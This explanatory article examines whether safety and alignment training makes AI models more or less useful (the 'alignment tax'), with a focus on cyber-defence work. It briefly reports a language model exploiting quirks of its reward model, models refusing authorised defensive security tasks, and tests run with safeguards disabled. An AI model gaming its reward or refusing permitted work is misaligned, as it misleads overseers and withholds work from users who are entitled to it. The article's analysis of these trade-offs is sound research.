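# Negative alignment tax claims and the competitiveness of defensive AI

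## What the alignment tax measures and what defensive AI competes with

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, without causing harm. Researchers long expected that an aligned system would arrive later, cost more to run or perform worse than a system built without this work. This disadvantage is called the alignment tax. The 2022 essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and says the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, describes the best case as a tax of zero and the worst as the loss of all performance.

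Results published in 2022 suggested an outcome better than that best case. Some models became more useful after safety-minded training, and people began to write about a negative alignment tax. The claim appeals to people who defend computer networks, because they now use AI against attackers who use it too. If aligned models are better models, defenders can adopt them without giving anything up. Whether the results support that conclusion depends on which two systems researchers compared and on which tasks.

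### From base model to product

A large language model is a neural network, made of many layers of small computing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 independent experts, describes training as adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes. In pre-training, the first stage, the model guesses the next piece of text in a very large collection, and a wrong guess counts as a mistake. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, because some texts, such as exam papers, list one question after another.

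Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, lists the steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The developer collects prompts, has people write good answers, and trains the base model to imitate them. People then compare answers from the new model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the best-known form of preference training. Anthropic still uses human preferences, reporting in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial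 testing.

A developer who stops there, without training the model to refuse anything, has a helpful-only model. Laboratories keep such versions for testing because refusals hide what a model can do. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained model refused the tasks, so Anthropic could measure ability only with the helpful-only version. That version fell well short of running a campaign on its own.

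Refusal training, which comes next in most accounts, teaches a model to decline requests that look dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) recounts that OpenAI trained o3 this way, then trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method that looks at whether the answer is safe and puts less weight on how the request sounds. The effect on refusal rates varies a good deal between models. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares aligned and unaligned versions of the same models on XSTest, a set of prompts used to study false refusals. In English, the aligned Llama 3.3 70B refused one percentage point less often than its unaligned version, while the aligned Gemma 3 27B refused fourteen points more often.

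Safety training conventionally follows pre-training, but it can begin during pre-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models that received safety training earlier complied with harmless requests more often.

The last item is safeguard filters, which are classifiers separate from the model that read requests or answers and block or reroute the ones they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5 is public, and when its filters detect a cybersecurity topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant filters, and only vetted partners can use it. The developer can therefore remove a filter's share of the alignment tax for chosen users without retraining anything. Refusal training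 is harder to switch off for one customer because it is in the weights.

### Definition and forms of the tax

Fix a set of tasks and a budget, and run two systems on them. Then:

alignment tax = performance of the alternative − performance of the aligned system

The alignment tax is positive if the aligned system does worse than the unaligned alternative, and negative if it does better. The alternative should be the best unaligned system available, and much of the dispute about the sign depends on which system is chosen.

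The measured tax is also a net figure. Post-training makes a model fail some items that it used to get right and solve others that it used to get wrong, and the tax is only the difference. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures the losses and gains separately, using test items on grammar. In the languages with the most training data, models lost 8.0% of the items that they had solved before post-training. In those with little or no training data, they lost 25.4%, and most of the lost items were ones that the base model had learned only weakly. Grammar is very different from network security, but the result is a reason to be wary of averages, because a model can improve overall while a rare skill gets worse, and some defensive skills are rare.

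The formula holds cost and date fixed, but in practice a tax can instead appear as a higher cost or a later date. Leike divides alignment taxes into performance taxes, development taxes (researchers' time, computing power, payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes. Development taxes affect a defender only through a higher price or a later release, so the taxes that matter for defence are lower performance, higher running cost and later deployment. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* uses nearly the same division, into performance, cost and date.

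Leike estimates running cost by converting a performance loss into computing power. Suppose an aligned model scores lower than its rival but catches up if it drafts two answers and keeps the better one. It needs twice the computing power per request, which Leike counts as a 100% tax. His other example is a model that needs the best of four drafts on a tenth of its tasks. He puts that tax at 40%, but counting only the three extra drafts, as in the first example, would give 30%. The conversion works when extra attempts recover the loss, but it works badly for refusals because a filter that blocks a request will usually block the second attempt too.

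As for delay, Leike recalls that the whole post-training sequence took about nine months for GPT-3, and that OpenAI later cut this to three by reusing data and code. He doubts the saving will last, since more capable models will at some point need different techniques. A delay of months means lost sales for a commercial developer, and it does more harm to a defender if attackers' tools improve in the meantime.

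### Which alternative?

An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Three versions of one model attempt 100 ordinary requests (drafting, summarising, everyday coding) and 100 security tasks, at equal cost. The product is the helpful-only model with honesty training, refusal training and a filter added.

| Version | Ordinary requests solved | Security tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 15 |
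| Helpful-only model | 80 | 60 |
| Product | 82 | 45 |

Against the base model, the product's tax is 40 − 82 = −42 on ordinary requests and 15 − 45 = −30 on security tasks. Anyone who makes only this comparison will report a large negative tax on both. The same product's tax against the helpful-only model is −2 on ordinary requests and +15 on security tasks.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come close to a real example. Anthropic reports that Fable 5, the public version, scores about as well as Mythos 5 when its filters don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do. Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, so the tax on Fable 5 is near zero for most work and large for some security work.

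People who argue for a negative tax tend to use the first baseline. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay that helped spread the phrase, rests partly on the observation that GPT-4 is far more useful than GPT-4-base. This is true, and much of the improvement comes from preference training. One commenter objected that raters told to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness would probably have produced an even more capable model. The essay's defenders answered that RLHF drives much of the difference between the two models, which goes far beyond a few refusals. Both can be right, because they are comparing GPT-4 with different baselines. But the tax is defined relative to the best available alternative, which is rarely a base model, so the commenter's baseline is better, even though the prediction about it was a guess.

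Another commenter pointed out that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while safe advanced AI remains harder to build than dangerous advanced AI. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* includes a blunter version of this worry, that calling RLHF a "tax" is a category error if it provides no safety worth mentioning. The objection is a fair warning about the word "aligned", which in these comparisons means only that a model has gone through the training described above. But it doesn't change the measured differences. The same essay compares AI with cars. Early safety work made cars usable and later safety features made the ride less pleasant, so a tax can be negative at one time and positive at another.

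Researchers outside the AI laboratories have few good baselines, because the laboratories seldom release helpful-only models. They instead use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and "uncensored" derivatives that hobbyists have edited to refuse less. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) tested four such pairs on 30 small tasks, including locating a planted flaw, proving that it could be triggered and checking a patch. Which version did better depended on the model family. The standard Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 0.7% of runs and its uncensored derivative in 14.0%, while the standard Qwen2.5-Coder 7B succeeded in 5.3% and its derivative in 2.0%.

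Both pairs support only limited conclusions. The Qwen result is eight successes against three, with 150 runs on each side. The standard Gemma 31B never visibly refused, and it also trailed its derivative on ordinary coding tasks, so something other than caution about security affected its performance. David and Gervais warn that editing the weights may change more than refusals. Comparisons that use a developer's own unrestricted version also need to define "unrestricted". Anthropic says in one place that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than the public model, and in another that it has no safeguards.

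### What defensive AI has to do

How large a tax is tolerable depends on the competition. Leike thinks that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch suppliers, but that a tenfold or hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research, which don't have to compete. Defensive AI competes with attackers who are trying to break into the systems it protects.

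Defensive AI is AI that protects systems or people against an adversary. Most of the direct evidence about it comes from cyber defence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists the main jobs as finding and fixing vulnerabilities, detecting intrusions and responding to attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) gives a more detailed list, drawn from students who defended live systems against professional attackers in a competition. The students asked language models for help with eight kinds of task: taking malware apart, looking for weak points, handling incidents, hardening machines, managing passwords and other credentials, setting up firewalls, scanning networks and reading logs.

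Defenders also have to verify and fix the flaws they find. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how the company does this on its own systems. Agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) inventory what needs protecting, search it for weaknesses, try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy, find the team that owns the code, then write and test a patch. OpenAI reports that 37% of the findings were duplicates, that the agents could reproduce 19.5% at runtime, and that the false-positive rate after that step was 0.81%. This filtering matters because people have to read the reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a European review of 27 software projects in which maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them as genuine.

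Reproducing a flaw means triggering it, which is also what an attacker does. David and Gervais say that refusing to discuss exploits is often desirable in ordinary chat, but the same refusal can break an authorised defensive job halfway through. In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026), a security specialist at Cisco Talos, uses the title phrase for this cost and contrasts the restrictions on frontier models with the lack of restrictions on adversaries. His is a vendor's view, but his comparison is the one that matters to a defender. A network is no safer because its defender's model outperforms a base model, since attackers don't have to use a base model.

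Defensive AI competes with the best system an adversary can use, which is weaker than the best system in existence. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. But the institute had disabled the model's safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion. Criminals cannot simply rent that version. They can download an open-weight model and run it without being monitored, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards on such models are easier to remove. OpenAI accordingly measures the defenders' head start as the gap between frontier and open-weight models, and adds that defenders also benefit from being able to give their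 agents direct access to their own code.

Suppose, in the invented example, that attackers have an altered open-weight model that solves 50 of the security tasks. A defender with the helpful-only model solves 10 more than the attackers. A defender with the public product solves 5 fewer, even though that product has a negative tax against its base model on both sets of tasks. Real attackers and defenders perform different tasks, so the difference in scores is only a rough measure of who has the advantage.

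Most findings of a negative tax come from the left-hand column of that table, but defenders' work falls in the right-hand column. A gain measured on ordinary users' requests might still predict a gain against an adversary, since a model that follows long instructions and truthfully reports which tests it ran should be better at sorting vulnerability reports as well as drafting letters. But refusal training and filters interfere most with the kind of request that defenders make, and ordinary users seldom have an opponent who is trying to make the model fail.

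## How preference training raised usefulness, and which skills it cost

Most of the evidence for a negative alignment tax comes from preference training, but one early result came from an experiment that did not change the model's weights. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless, and tested how well a base model could meet that definition by imitation. They placed 14 invented conversations with an assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each request, and the base model responded in the assistant's manner.

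With the conversations in their prompt, the models did better on a test of choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of several answers. Small models scored lower on ordinary language and coding tests, presumably because the long prompt confused them. Larger models, up to 52 billion weights, scored about the same with the conversations as without. The prompt therefore made large models better behaved with almost no loss of ability, and since no weights had changed, they must already have been capable of the behaviour.

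### How RLHF works

A 4,600-word prompt is clumsy and can only elicit behaviour the model has already seen. RLHF changes the model's weights instead. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers for GPT-3 to imitate. For each of another 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

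The reward model learns from these pairs. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r, and the difference between two such numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 73%; with a three-point lead it is 95%. Training penalises the reward model by −log P, where P is the chance it gave to the answer the rater preferred, so a confident wrong prediction draws a much larger penalty than a hesitant one.

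Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, but the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained language models against the first reward model and checked the results with the second. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit quirks of the first.

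To limit this, the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

score = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model gives it. The coefficient β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the model in training is 100 times more likely than the starting model to give a certain answer. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so at β = 0.02, close to the best value that Ouyang and colleagues found, the penalty takes 0.09 points off the answer's score. The answer can still score well if raters clearly like it. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty.

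No penalty of this kind removes the influence of the raters' own habits. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward humility, and they suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. These results support the case for a negative alignment tax, but they reflect a particular mix of tasks. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% asked for classification or question answering.

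The same training lowered performance on standard benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues tested each model with and without a few solved examples in the prompt. The scores are for the 175-billion-weight models. Higher is better, though the scales differ between tests.

| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF | RLHF plus pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2), no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
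| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2), with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag), no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

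The last column shows the results when Ouyang and colleagues also kept training the model on ordinary pre-training text during reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the lost performance without making raters like the answers less, and the HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well. On the 1.3-billion-weight model, the losses remained even when they raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value.

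The remedy replaced part of the performance tax with extra computing, because the added text doubled the training time of this stage. The whole reinforcement learning run for the largest model still took only 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

Some of the score drops in the table probably don't reflect lost knowledge. Without examples, the model trained only to imitate contractors scored 15.8 on DROP, far below GPT-3. With four solved passages in the prompt, it scored slightly above GPT-3, so it could evidently still do the reasoning. My best guess is that style caused the low score, because DROP rewards a short phrase such as "25 to 44", and a model trained to be helpful tends to write full sentences.

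The drop on SQuADv2 under plain RLHF looks more like a real loss of skill, because the model scored 18 points below GPT-3 even when the prompt included examples.

Preference training helps people who want a story or a list of ideas, but it can hurt those who need exact facts from a document. Defenders often need such facts, since reading logs and incident reports is closer to the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuADv2 than to brainstorming.

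### Small and large models

Bai and colleagues got a better result without mixing in any pre-training text. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion weights, to be both helpful and harmless, and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The small models got worse. When the prompt held no examples, the two largest, at 13 and 52 billion weights, improved on everything except trivia questions. When it held examples, they stayed level. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models.

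Model size cannot fully explain why the results differ. Plain RLHF lowered InstructGPT's HellaSwag score in a model more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest, while Bai and colleagues saw HellaSwag improve. OpenAI first trained its model to imitate written answers, then used a reward model with 6 billion weights. Anthropic went straight to reinforcement learning, with reward models of up to 52 billion weights. The teams also used different tests, and Anthropic's seven benchmarks did not include reading comprehension or translation, where InstructGPT's losses were worst.

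Bai and colleagues note that nearly all the human comparisons were of answers written by 52-billion-weight models, so the small models learned from judgments of text unlike their own. The multiple-choice format also helped large models and hurt small ones. Both factors may partly explain the threshold of roughly 10 billion weights often quoted from this work.

### Skills the base model already had

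RLHF can make a model more useful without teaching it any facts. A base model can already produce a good answer to a question, and RLHF elicits this existing skill by making the good answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for. It answered in about half of its attempts. In the attempt shown in the paper, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead. InstructGPT answered such questions reliably, though its feedback data contained very little code.

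Better prompts shrink the gain from preference training, as expected if the training elicits skills the model already has. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. In Anthropic's benchmarks, a few examples in the prompt removed the advantage that preference training gave large models.

Coding is the clearest case. Bai and colleagues took models already trained on Python and trained them with RLHF on ordinary conversations that contained almost no code. The 52-billion-parameter model then solved more programming problems than before, whether it had one attempt per problem or a hundred. But the version without RLHF did slightly better still when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

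Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, reward grew in proportion to the square root of the model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point. This divergence is the average of the log ratio in the drift penalty. Small changes to the model explain the pattern. A change of size ε raises reward in proportion to ε and KL divergence in proportion to ε², so doubling the gain in reward takes four times the divergence. The pattern therefore suggests that most of RLHF consists of small adjustments to the starting model. Bai and colleagues tentatively propose that training selects among existing behaviours while the pattern holds, and that new skills would show up as a departure from it. They call the distinction "subtle, perhaps ill-defined", and the pattern alone cannot settle which is happening.

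Preference training still helps a user who types a question and takes the first answer, even if the gain comes from eliciting abilities the base model already had. The source of the gain matters more in a contest, because an attacker with a base model can easily copy an elicitation gain by writing a better prompt or running some helpfulness training, without making the model harmless.

### The helpful half and the harmless half

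*The case for a negative alignment tax*, by the company AE Studio, uses RLHF as its main example. Its strongest evidence is that all the leading laboratories adopted RLHF, including some that AE Studio thinks hardly care about alignment, because models without it could not compete. AE Studio concludes that a safety technique can spread because it is profitable.

The commenter who suspected that helpfulness ratings caused the gain in usefulness also argued that creating an RLHF model might have a negative alignment tax, since raters left to their own judgment reward both usefulness and decency. The commenter added that running the model still has a positive tax, because it refuses some requests. AE Studio replied that some techniques can merely be used for either alignment or capabilities, while in RLHF the capability gain is "an integral part of how the technique functions".

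The 2022 experiments support the commenter. InstructGPT was close to a helpful-only model. Its raters put helpfulness first during training, and Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it follows harmful instructions. The 175-billion-parameter version scored 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity when told to be biased, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. InstructGPT's win over a model 100 times larger is therefore little evidence about harmlessness.

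Bai and colleagues collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowd workers chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the worse of the two. A reward model trained on only one set of ratings did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets conflicted. Early versions of the assistant scored well on harmlessness by recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts.

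The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness shrank as models grew. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training the reward model, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. Their benchmark gains came from models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, so harmlessness training doesn't necessarily eliminate those gains, though it may not have contributed to them.

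Helpfulness and harmlessness aren't completely separate. None of the 14 conversations that Askell and colleagues wrote showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. Some harmlessness seems to come with the role of a helpful assistant. AE Studio's reply holds for that part, but not for the separate training to refuse, which a developer can include or leave out. The laboratories' enthusiasm for RLHF as a whole doesn't show which part they valued.

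AE Studio's writers themselves warn of safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Preference scores invite it, because raters like competent answers. Figures in Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, illustrate the problem, although the paper has a different purpose. They cover three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model:

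| Qwen2.5 version | General knowledge (MMLU) | Helpful, honest, harmless (HHH) | Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 37.1 | 65.8 | 38.4 |
| 3 billion | 65.4 | 80.5 | 43.1 |
| 7 billion | 73.5 | 88.8 | 44.8 |

The HHH score rises with general knowledge, while resistance to harmful requests hardly changes. After Sun and colleagues gave the largest version extra safety training, its StrongReject score rose to 95.5 and its HHH score slipped to 88.4. Three models from one family are a small sample, but anyone measuring alignment by HHH alone would have attributed most of the progress here to scale and missed the improvement from safety training.

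### What added safety training costs

Sun and colleagues came closer than the 2022 studies to isolating the effect of training a model to be harmless. They started with two models that already followed instructions, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and trained them on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Their measure of the tax can be negative, indicating a gain, but they mostly found losses.

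| Model and test | Before | After safety training | With gradient projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen, following precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen, general knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Llama, resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama, following precise instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
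| Llama, general knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

Safety training lowered general knowledge scores by one or two points and instruction-following scores by 12 and 24. Helpfulness training had made models useful largely by teaching them to follow instructions, so safety training was undoing some of the improvement that people cite as a negative alignment tax.

Sun and colleagues propose gradient projection, shown in the last column, as a remedy. At each step of training, the gradient gives the direction to change the weights. The method computes one gradient for the safety examples and others for small sets of general tasks, then removes the part of the safety gradient that overlaps with the general ones. In two dimensions, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the general tasks depend on the direction (1, 0), the training step becomes (0, 4). For small steps, this leaves performance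 on the general tasks unchanged.

Preference training recovered nearly all of the instruction-following ability that Qwen had lost and 60% of what Llama had lost, though Qwen's general knowledge fell further. It took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain imitation. Mixing in general examples, much as OpenAI had done, took over four hours and weakened the safety gains.

Sun and colleagues report an "average gain" of 34% for Qwen after ordinary safety training and 43% with projection, which could be mistaken for a large negative tax. The average is taken over ten percentage changes, four of them in safety scores. One safety test, on which Qwen rose from 16.0 to 65.8, contributes 31 of the 34 points. Most of the further rise to 43% comes from a test of factual questions, where the score went from 0.5% to 3.0%. Sun and colleagues advise reading the individual scores alongside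 the average.

Projection is meant to reduce the tax to zero. It removes the overlap between safety training and general skills whether that overlap helps or hurts, so it would also discard a change that improved both. It protects only the skills that the developer includes in the reference set. When Sun and colleagues protected helpfulness alone, the factual score stayed at 1.9%, but it reached 3.4% when they also protected truthfulness. A developer who leaves security work out of the set has no particular reason to expect those skills to survive.

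*Safety Tax*, a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, reports that safety training harmed reasoning more than other abilities in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Young (2026) cites this paper in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* and also describes a 2026 method by Niu and colleagues that resembles gradient projection. That method kept losses below 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions of up to 2.67% in mathematics and coding. These losses are small, but coding is the tested skill closest to a defender's work.

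### A tax rate that cannot be negative

Young's own contribution is a mathematical theory of why some skills suffer more than others. A model represents each input as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Safety training shifts the point by a limited distance B. The tax rate for a capability is then the squared cosine of the angle α between its direction and the safety direction:

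tax rate = cos² α

If the safety and capability directions are at right angles, the rate is 0, and training can improve safety without affecting the capability. If they coincide, the rate is 1, and Young concludes that any safety gain requires a loss of capability.

That conclusion has the sign wrong. If the directions coincide, a move towards safety also improves capability. With B = 1 and an angle of 60° (cosine 0.5), moving the full distance in the safety direction raises safety by 1 and capability by 0.5. At 120° the cosine is −0.5, and the same move lowers capability by 0.5. The squared cosine is 0.25 in both cases, so the tax rate is the same for a gain as for an equal loss. It always lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot represent a negative tax.

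Young includes a result headed "negative tax", but it describes when a planned improvement in capability also raises safety, not the reverse. In the 60° example, a developer who holds capability fixed can raise safety by 0.87, and one who lets capability rise by 0.5 can raise it by 1. The geometry therefore allows joint gains, and the tax rate would reflect them if it used the plain cosine instead of the squared cosine. With the squared cosine, a high tax rate means only that safety training will affect the skill strongly, for better or worse.

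Another part of Young's theory doesn't depend on the sign. Young argues that some overlap arises because a model must pack many features into limited space, and that this overlap shrinks as models grow. Other overlap comes from the task itself and remains at any size. In Young's example, the same chemistry knowledge serves both legitimate work and the making of dangerous compounds. Finding software flaws looks like a similar case.

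Young reports no experiments, and existing data offer only a rough check. Under the theory, the tax on translation should fall as models grow. In InstructGPT, plain RLHF lowered French-to-English translation scores by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion weights, 9.8 at 6 billion and 14.8 at 175 billion. These results don't support the prediction, but they don't refute it either, because InstructGPT's training aimed mainly at helpfulness and nobody measured the angles the theory concerns. Young also limits the analysis to average inputs, and expects the tax to be higher for safety that must hold against an adversary.

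## Whether honesty training makes models more useful

Refusal training teaches a model to do less of what people ask, so some loss of usefulness is unsurprising. Honesty training seems more likely to produce a negative alignment tax, because nearly every user wants true answers and an accurate account of what the model did. But honesty training targets several skills, which don't always improve together.

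Factual accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. Admitting ignorance, or abstaining, means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. The last skill is reporting truthfully what the model itself did, such as which tests it ran and which it skipped.

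A model that gets 80% of its answers right and expresses certainty about all of them is accurate but poorly calibrated. Calibration can be easier than accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so, while a model that knows a little has to estimate its confidence. Admitting doubt doesn't catch every error, though. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that some wrong answers are common misconceptions, which models learn from their training text and repeat confidently, rather than guesses.

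### Why tests reward guessing

Researchers call a model's plausible false statements hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a base model will produce some of them even if its training text contains no errors. They imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are plausible but false. The model's own probabilities serve to sort them, and a statement counts as "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Then:

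error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the quiz sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which is small after pre-training. For the birthday of someone the training text never mentions, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so V is 1 and E is 364. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold, so it labels every date "false" and gets half the quiz wrong. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, close to the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

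That model is calibrated in this technical sense because its probabilities match the information it has, yet its answer is almost always false. Post-training has to teach it to answer "I don't know" instead. For this reason, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) expect a well-aligned model to lose this kind of calibration (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*).

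The usual tests reward models for guessing instead of admitting that they don't know. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair that contains hallucinations.

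Now subtract L points for each wrong answer. A guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only if p is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, guessing pays above 50% confidence. With a penalty of 3 it pays above 75%, and with a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.)

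OpenAI has published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of this table show those results with different penalties applied.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer given | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
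| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini gave 51 more answers than the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini and got two more right. If gpt-5-thinking-mini is the aligned system and o4-mini the alternative, the alignment tax is 2 points with no penalty for wrong answers and −47 points with a penalty of 1 point for each. Even a penalty of 0.05 points reverses the ranking.

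The example shows how much the scoring rule matters, but it is weak evidence about honesty training because the models differ in more than honesty. The cautious model was also not very good at abstaining when it would have been wrong. It was right on 46% of the questions it answered, so with a penalty of 1 it would have scored higher by answering nothing, though the questions mentioned no penalty.

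Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question so that a model can guess when errors carry little penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who selects by accuracy would reject the technique. Under open rubrics, developers have an incentive to adopt it.

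A company that buys an AI product can score the product's behaviour in the same way. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for products that look up documents before answering. It sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 4, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 80%, and it doesn't tell the products about the rule.

Better scoring can show the value of a model's caution, but the model still has to learn when to be cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to teach this through reinforcement learning, with some reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly "without severely degrading performance", and larger models handled this trade-off best. Measured by accuracy alone, the result is a small positive alignment tax, which users may gladly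 accept in return for fewer errors.

### Training on honesty and other beneficial traits

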